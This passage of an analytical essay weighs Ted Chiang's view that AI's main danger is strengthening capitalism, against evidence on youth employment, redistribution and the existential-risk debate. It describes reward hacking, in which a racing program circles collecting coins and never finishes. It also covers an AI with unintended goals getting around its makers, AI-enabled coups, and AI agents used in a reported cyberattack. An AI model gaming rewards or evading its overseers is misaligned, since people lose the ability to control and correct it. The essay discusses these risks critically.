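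They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in the whole sample grew by about 6 per cent, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it grew by about 4 per cent. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, it fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest, compared with 15 per cent lower a year earlier. There was no comparable gap among older workers.

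The gap comes from companies hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. Young people already in those jobs were not leaving or losing them more often than before. Base pay hardly differed between more and less exposed occupations, although the data leave out bonuses and shares. The fall in employment was concentrated in jobs where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, while employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced staff, where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

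Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that they have not shown that AI caused this, and there are three good reasons for caution:

- **Education.** Exposed jobs tend to need a degree. In the authors' preferred sample, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 per cent relative to the least exposed fifth. Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation halves this to 9 per cent. But AI may be especially good at what people learn in college, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect.
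- **The pandemic.** Exposed occupations boomed in 2020 and were already losing ground before ChatGPT. They had returned to roughly their earlier position by November 2022, though, and then kept falling.
- **The sample.** ADP's clients are larger than the average employer. In a national survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew by only 2.2 percentage points from 2022 to 2024, which could be chance. The comparable figure in the ADP data was 13.2.

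The paper cites work by Eckhardt and Goldschlag and by Gimbel and colleagues that also found no widespread decline in jobs exposed to AI. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that much of the apparent link between AI and reduced hiring of beginners disappears once they account for remote work, which may also make companies less willing to hire them. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors tried to reproduce this result with payroll data but still found a link.

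AI is probably already leaving some young people without first jobs, but nobody knows how many. This is the best evidence so far for Chiang's fear about jobs, though it doesn't look much like the mass layoffs he imagines managers using AI to carry out. It also doesn't show what will happen next. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues make no forecast, and point out that earlier waves of technology ended with people still in work and real wages rising. That outcome didn't help the Luddites, who needed their wages at the time.

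### Redistribution

Mowshowitz thinks Chiang has made a case for redistribution rather than against AI. Anyone who believes that owners have too much and workers too little should want higher taxes and better benefits whether or not AI exists. If AI makes inequality worse, that is a reason for more redistribution, but not for doing without AI.

This objection is largely right, and Chiang partly concedes it. In his thought experiment about a world run like Scandinavia, he assumes that the same technology would be much less frightening if people shared its benefits more widely.

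Mowshowitz also finds it "very non-obvious" that AI will increase inequality. The payroll study gives this doubt some support, because the occupations most exposed to AI are better paid on average. If AI mostly reduces demand for well-paid office workers, pay could become more equal among workers even while owners take a larger share of total income.

One reader of Mowshowitz's post suggested that the answer might change over time. At first, people who lost office jobs could find other work and live well on cheap AI services. Later, robots might do that work for less than it costs to feed a person, so nobody could live on wages. The second stage is pure speculation, but it shows why reassuring figures from 2026 don't settle what will happen later.

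In the extracts on NAB Amplify, Chiang writes that by building AI to do people's jobs, researchers are concentrating wealth so much that government will have to step in to prevent "societal collapse". Those who count on government to redistribute that wealth are making a problem worse and leaving someone else to solve it. He adds that if researchers can't find ways for AI to reduce the concentration of wealth, it is hard to call the technology neutral, let alone beneficial.

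Elon Musk, a good example of the attitude Chiang has in mind, has called for a "universal high income", paid by federal cheque, as the best response to unemployment caused by AI. Slashdot's *Tech CEOs Call for a Universal Basic Income* quotes Scott Santens, who has campaigned for a basic income, calling Musk's remark "a marketing tactic". According to Slashdot, economists tend to prefer narrower measures such as retraining. LPE Project notes that one could see Musk's plans to use chatbots in the federal government as a pretext for cutting the state and its safety net.

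The disagreement is mostly about whether governments can be relied on to share out the gains from AI. If they can, Mowshowitz is right and AI companies should get on with their work. Otherwise, companies that make redistribution necessary can't excuse themselves by pointing to a policy that nobody has enacted. Talk of collapse, however, goes far beyond the data, since American unemployment is about 4 per cent.

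### Can AI help labour?

Chiang returned to the subject in an interview published on 30 October 2026. He told the science-fiction writer Charlie Jane Anders (2026), in *A.I. Stories in the Age of AI Hype*, that "it is very easy to see how A.I. helps capital against labor" but very hard to see how it helps labour against capital. He also objected that AI's promoters call it just a tool, like a hammer, while insisting it will transform the world in a way hammers do not.

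The important word is "against". AI clearly helps many workers do their jobs, and the payroll study found steady or growing employment where people use it that way. But a worker who produces more is not necessarily in a stronger position to demand a raise, especially if the same tool makes her easier to replace. Some uses would strengthen her position. She could ask a chatbot whether her employer has underpaid her overtime, or have it explain a contract that she could not afford to show a lawyer. But her employer already has a lawyer and can use the same chatbot.

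One proposal would have workers bargain collectively over the information that AI companies need from them. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, start from an old problem in economics. Information is expensive to produce but costs almost nothing to copy, so in a competitive market its price falls towards zero. Journalists, researchers and artists then earn little from their work, while most of its value goes to whoever can collect and process it on the largest scale. AI widens this gap by making such processing much easier.

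Vincent and colleagues propose a remedy that resembles a trade union. A single journalist who refuses to let an AI company train on her articles has no power over the company, because its model will be hardly any worse without them. An organisation that represents most journalists could withhold enough articles to make the model noticeably worse, so it could negotiate payment and what the company may do with the material. They argue that AI companies would benefit too, since people who share in the profits have a reason to keep producing good information.

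For this to work, the members would have to stop companies from getting the same material elsewhere without paying. Governments would also need to make clear that such groups do not break competition law, which normally forbids independent sellers to set prices together. The authors doubt that regulation alone would be enough, given the political influence of AI companies. They don't expect freely available models to solve the problem either, because profiting from those also takes capital.

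This is a plausible answer to Chiang, but so far it is only a plan. Organisations would also be bargaining mostly over future material, since AI companies have already copied much of what people have written.

Ordinary collective bargaining has a better record. The Hollywood writers who were on strike when Chiang's essay appeared won a contract in September 2023 that stops studios from requiring them to use AI. Even Mowshowitz, who dismisses the phrase "economic justice", had urged them to stand firm and get rules in place while they could. But the writers had a strong union, and studios still needed them. A graduate who can't find a job has no employer to strike against, and probably has little information that an AI company would pay for.

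## Runaway AI or runaway companies: the dispute over existential risk

Chiang takes a view on runaway AI, although his case about blame and jobs doesn't depend on it. He doubts that an AI would resist being switched off, and he says that capitalism already does. The passage, which Idiolect's *Capitalism is the machine* (2024) reproduces, begins by calling AI dangerous "inasmuch as it increases the power of capitalism". Read strictly, this means that AI has no other dangers, though a looser reading is that this is the only danger worth talking about.

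Some readers think Chiang goes further and claims that talk of runaway AI draws attention away from the damage AI already does. One of them, commenting on Scott Alexander's reply to the 2017 BuzzFeed essay, took Chiang to mean that AI is "just a distraction". In the 2023 passage, Chiang comes closest to this claim when he mentions capitalism's campaign to stop people from "considering any alternatives". But he means alternatives to capitalism, and he does not accuse people who warn about AI of taking part in the campaign there.

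Chiang came closer to alleging a plot in 2017, when he wrote that "it'd be tempting to say" that scaremongering about superintelligent AI was "a deliberate ploy" by companies like Google and Facebook to distract people from the sale of their data to advertisers. The economist Joshua Gans quotes the sentence in Digitopoly's *Ted Chiang gets a ton of economics wrong*. But Chiang did not quite say it, and elsewhere in the essay, in a passage that New Savanna reprints, he called the fears "probably genuine". He also offered a milder explanation, that people distract themselves because working out how to make an AI friendly is more fun than regulating industry, just as planning for a zombie apocalypse is more fun than dealing with global warming.

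### Alexander and Gans

Alexander accepted much of the comparison between companies and runaway machines. He wrote on Slate Star Codex that everyone at Facebook knows users value offline friendships, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. He expects a superintelligence to be similar, in that it could understand what people want and still not care.

He rejected using the likeness between companies and runaway AI to dismiss the risk from AI. A fusion power plant would resemble a star in many ways, but nobody concludes that stars are the real fusion plants and that engineers will never build one. If anything, the likeness should make people more worried, because companies prove that something can pursue a narrow goal while knowing that people want other things too.

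Alexander also attacked the idea that billionaires were projecting their own ruthlessness onto AI. As a psychiatrist, he is wary of such explanations because one can invent them for any belief. The fear also predates the billionaires' interest, since Bostrom, at Oxford, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it before Silicon Valley took it up. Alexander compared the argument to dismissing global warming because Hollywood stars campaign against it and Hollywood has had terrible scandals.

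Alexander complained that Chiang had given no direct argument against the danger, but one of Alexander's commenters found one. Chiang had written that "superintelligence" is so vague that it could equally well mean a benevolent genie or a mathematician who only proves theorems. That is a fair reply to anyone who is certain of doom. But as another commenter pointed out, if a superintelligence could take any of a billion forms, there is no reason to assume that most of them are safe.

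Chiang believed that society had failed to make companies serve the public good, and found it ironic that technologists hoped to do better with AI. Gans thought this failure should make Chiang more worried about AI, yet Chiang called the fear absurd. "So I am lost," Gans wrote. He also disputed some of the economics. He thought Facebook offered no ad-free paid version because users would not pay more than the adverts earn, which he saw as an ordinary business decision rather than a sign of an obsession with advertising.

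The complaints about projection and Facebook matter less against the 2023 essay, because its McKinsey argument doesn't depend on anyone's psychology or on how Facebook makes money. Alexander's main objection still applies, which is that Chiang's reinterpretation of the paperclip story replaces one disaster with another and gives no reason why both could not happen.

Gans's puzzle is harder to escape in 2023 than in 2017. If capitalism will do anything to avoid being switched off, it will presumably also protect its most profitable machines. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x risk*, which argues that the left should take AI seriously, suggests that it might be easier to unplug the New York Stock Exchange or Amazon's cloud computing service than a superintelligent AI. A company whose income depended on such a system would have a strong financial reason to keep it running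 after the first signs of trouble. One of Alexander's commenters concluded that restraining companies is part of making AI safe, because companies that care mostly about money are the most likely to build a dangerous AI.

The best defence of Chiang is that he is ranking dangers, not disproving one. Several of Alexander's readers took this view, saying that the 2017 essay was about capitalism and used AI only as a way into the subject. That reading fits well with Chiang's remark that the power of the big technology companies concerned him far more. But he also denied the danger when he wrote that the doomsayers' sincerity does not mean that their fears "reflect a real threat".

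A ranking of dangers also has to account for how bad each one is. James Koppel, a programmer who signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, argued that nobody should build powerful AI if it has even a 1 per cent chance of wiping out humanity. A 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so someone who thinks runaway AI is very unlikely could still rank it first. Chiang may reasonably distrust such calculations, since they can justify almost anything if the probability is a guess. Still, to defend his ranking, Chiang needs either a much lower probability than Koppel's or a reason to think society has to choose which danger to deal with.

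### The doubt about self-improvement

Chiang thinks the probability is small mainly because of his 2021 argument against an intelligence explosion. The University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* quotes him as saying that the idea becomes "less plausible" the more one examines its hidden assumptions. The computer scientist Cal Newport similarly argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that OpenAI and Anthropic are unable to create superintelligent AI, though he thinks the attempt can do damage. Newport was responding to several Anthropic employees who had said online that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years.

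Chiang's argument works best against the idea of a single program that rewrites itself without limit. But a company could set thousands of copies of an AI to work on AI research, each reading the others' results. That would look more like a civilisation than a single mind, and Chiang agrees that a civilisation can improve itself. His argument therefore allows this kind of progress, though shortages of computing power or slow experiments might still hold it back.

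An AI could also escape control without an intelligence explosion. It would need unintended goals and enough skill to get around its makers. Such goals are already common in simple systems. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) gives the example of a racing-game program told to get the highest score. It may drive in circles collecting coins that keep reappearing, and never finish the race.

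They also recount an exchange about GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Russell asked Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher who knew the model well, whether it had developed internal goals and was using them to choose its answers. Bubeck replied, "We have no idea." His answer makes Chiang's confidence look premature, because people who worked closely with the technology couldn't rule out what he doubts, though it isn't evidence that GPT-4 had such goals.

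### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Other critics made the distraction claim much more firmly than Chiang did. A 2023 editorial in the journal Nature, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". That October, Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) warned against letting nightmare scenarios "strategically distract from more immediate concerns", including racist policing and hiring systems that mark down women's CVs. Schneier had signed the statement on extinction five months earlier.

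The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms depends on a sequence of events, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step. In one version, such talk makes AI sound powerful, this attracts hype and investment, and the hype then draws attention away from present harms. But ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear, in which case the fear did not cause the investment. It is also unclear why more investment would make people care less about biased software. AI companies talk a good deal about immediate harms, since those are the ones that damage their brands.

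In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. Most participants were American, and 1,500 were British. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the headlines would differ only in subject.

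The headlines about extinction slightly raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction claim were true, ratings of immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses should have fallen. The table compares those ratings with the control group's.

| Rating of AI's immediate harms | First test | Repeat in June 2024 |
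|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, but could be chance |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36, but could be chance | +0.07, but could be chance |
| Size of the impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, but could be chance |

Only one of the six figures, a fall of 0.42, suggests distraction. It just missed the usual standard for a reliable result after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the many comparisons they made, and it did not reappear in June. The June experiment was the better test because it had 4,800 participants and each rated every statement, whereas participants in the earlier experiments rated only one of each kind. Every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

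This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or jobs, but much weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage. Participants could also rate both kinds of danger highly, whereas newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, that the experiments are evidence against individuals being distracted but don't show what happens to research money, expertise and regulation. It cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms.

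People who joined the public warnings also had these harms in mind. In spring 2023 Struckman and Kupiec, two MIT students, emailed 143 early signatories of the pause letter, heard from 37 and interviewed 21. Most did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but signed because technology leaders were finally saying that AI was too important to leave to the free market. None of the signatories thought the market could be fully trusted with AI.

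Many of them also shared Chiang's main fear. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought a handful of companies were close to becoming more powerful than the largest countries. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, objected that "mega companies" were making vast sums from publicly funded science and not sharing the wealth. Alejandro Bernardin, a computational biologist, feared one big company would end up with all the power, the work and the money.

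The sample is small and includes only people who chose to answer. Most of them did not expect an apocalypse, so their answers are also little evidence of whether people who do expect one neglect everything else. One finding does support the distraction claim. The students found that the public had heard the opinions of only a few famous signatories, such as Musk and Max Tegmark, the physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute. If so, a letter signed for many different reasons reached the public mostly as a warning about extinction.

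### Where the two sides have met

Tegmark's explanation of the danger is close to Chiang's. A month after signing the letter, he blamed the speed of AI development on Moloch, a monster in Allen Ginsberg's 1956 poem *Howl*. He uses the name for competition that drives everyone towards an outcome nobody chose. Each AI company might prefer to slow down, but none trusts its rivals to do the same. Chiang's machine that nobody can switch off works in much the same way. But Tegmark fears this competition will lead to machines that nobody controls, while Chiang is worried about the control their owners will have.

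Researchers who worry about existential risk have since taken up the concentration of power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies and governments serve ordinary people partly because they need their labor, taxes and military service. If AI takes over those roles, people could gradually and perhaps permanently lose their influence, without an AI revolt. Chiang could accept nearly all of this, but Kulveit and his colleagues think humanity as a whole could lose control, eventually including the shareholders.

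Tom Davidson and colleagues, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), consider a faster route. Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs the help of many soldiers and officials, who may refuse. A leader with sufficiently capable AI would need far fewer of them. Chiang also describes an obedient AI, but the stakes are much higher here, and they make perfect obedience look like a serious flaw. Chiang has legal, ordinary business in mind, while Davidson and his co-authors are concerned with an illegal seizure of power, possibly by the head of a government.

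The lawyer and programmer Matthew Butterick is closer to Chiang. In *Extinction-level capitalism* (2026), he argues that AI will gradually corrode liberal democracy if it simply works as intended, with no malfunction and no one intending harm. He borrows the political theorist Langdon Winner's example of a tomato-harvesting machine developed in California in the 1950s. The machine worked well, but it was so expensive that only large growers could buy it. By 1973 it had reduced the number of growers from about 4,000 to about 600 and eliminated some 32,000 jobs.

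Butterick expects AI companies to replace workers on a large scale and then keep them content with cheap or free "goodies", perhaps including food and health care. People who depend on a company for these things will hesitate to vote against it. They will also have fewer rights, because the American constitution stops the government from cutting off someone's unemployment benefit for criticising it, but no such rule binds a private company.

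This complicates Chiang's thought experiment about Scandinavia. Butterick thinks it matters who pays for generous benefits and who can withdraw them. He thinks even Norway, which saved its oil money in a public fund now worth over $2 trillion, has not entirely escaped the effects of easy wealth.

Butterick represents plaintiffs who are suing AI companies, so he is not a neutral observer. He writes that AI has so far "delivered middling results", which weakens his forecast of mass unemployment. He answers that executives will buy AI for what they imagine it can do. That could explain a wave of layoffs, but a company that replaced its staff with something that didn't work would soon have to hire people again. His argument is stronger if AI is good at the work. He is more cautious than Chiang on the question of extinction. He calls it "esoteric", like a lightning strike, and thinks slower and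 duller dangers deserve more attention.

In *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (August 2026), Schneier and Sanders quoted Chiang's line about fears of capitalism and tried to make it more precise. They class an AI's mixing up of facts as a technical problem. They argue that market incentives determine whether an AI assistant gives a doctor more time with each patient or lets the practice give her five times as many patients and sack four colleagues. They want to tax and redistribute profits, enforce competition law strongly and make companies answer to more than their majority shareholders.

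Chiang would presumably welcome most of that. But Schneier and Sanders do not want to slow AI down and oppose a pause in research. They would rather steer the technology, and they offer Apertus, an AI that Swiss public institutions built with licensed data and hydropower, as a model. Their two categories overlap more than they suggest. They list flattery by chatbots among the technical problems, but explain that developers train models to flatter because it pleases users, which is a commercial motive.

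Some problems also remain whoever owns the technology. A commenter on their essay quoted a report from The Register about a July 2026 cyberattack on Taiwan. According to the Israeli security firm Dream, suspected Chinese operatives used publicly available AI tools to break into government systems. In four days, AI agents took over 85 user accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. The attackers then moved on to the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. Another commenter was unimpressed because the agents had exploited ordinary weaknesses, such as guessable passwords, only faster than a human team could.

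But speed matters a great deal to whoever defends the network, and nobody carried out this attack for shareholder value. A third commenter noted that the free Chinese models Schneier and Sanders praise make such abilities available to everyone. Butterick also accepts that hacking is a danger of the technology itself. The attack is therefore a counterexample to Chiang's "inasmuch as", if he meant it strictly.

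In the Taiwan case, the agents apparently did what their operators wanted, so it is not an example of runaway AI. But they got into the computers of a nuclear safety agency without a body, which weakens one of Chiang's early reasons for calm. In 2017 he noted that the methods behind the best game-playing AI were of no use in the physical world, and that a robot able to walk into a kitchen and scramble some eggs was still a long way off.
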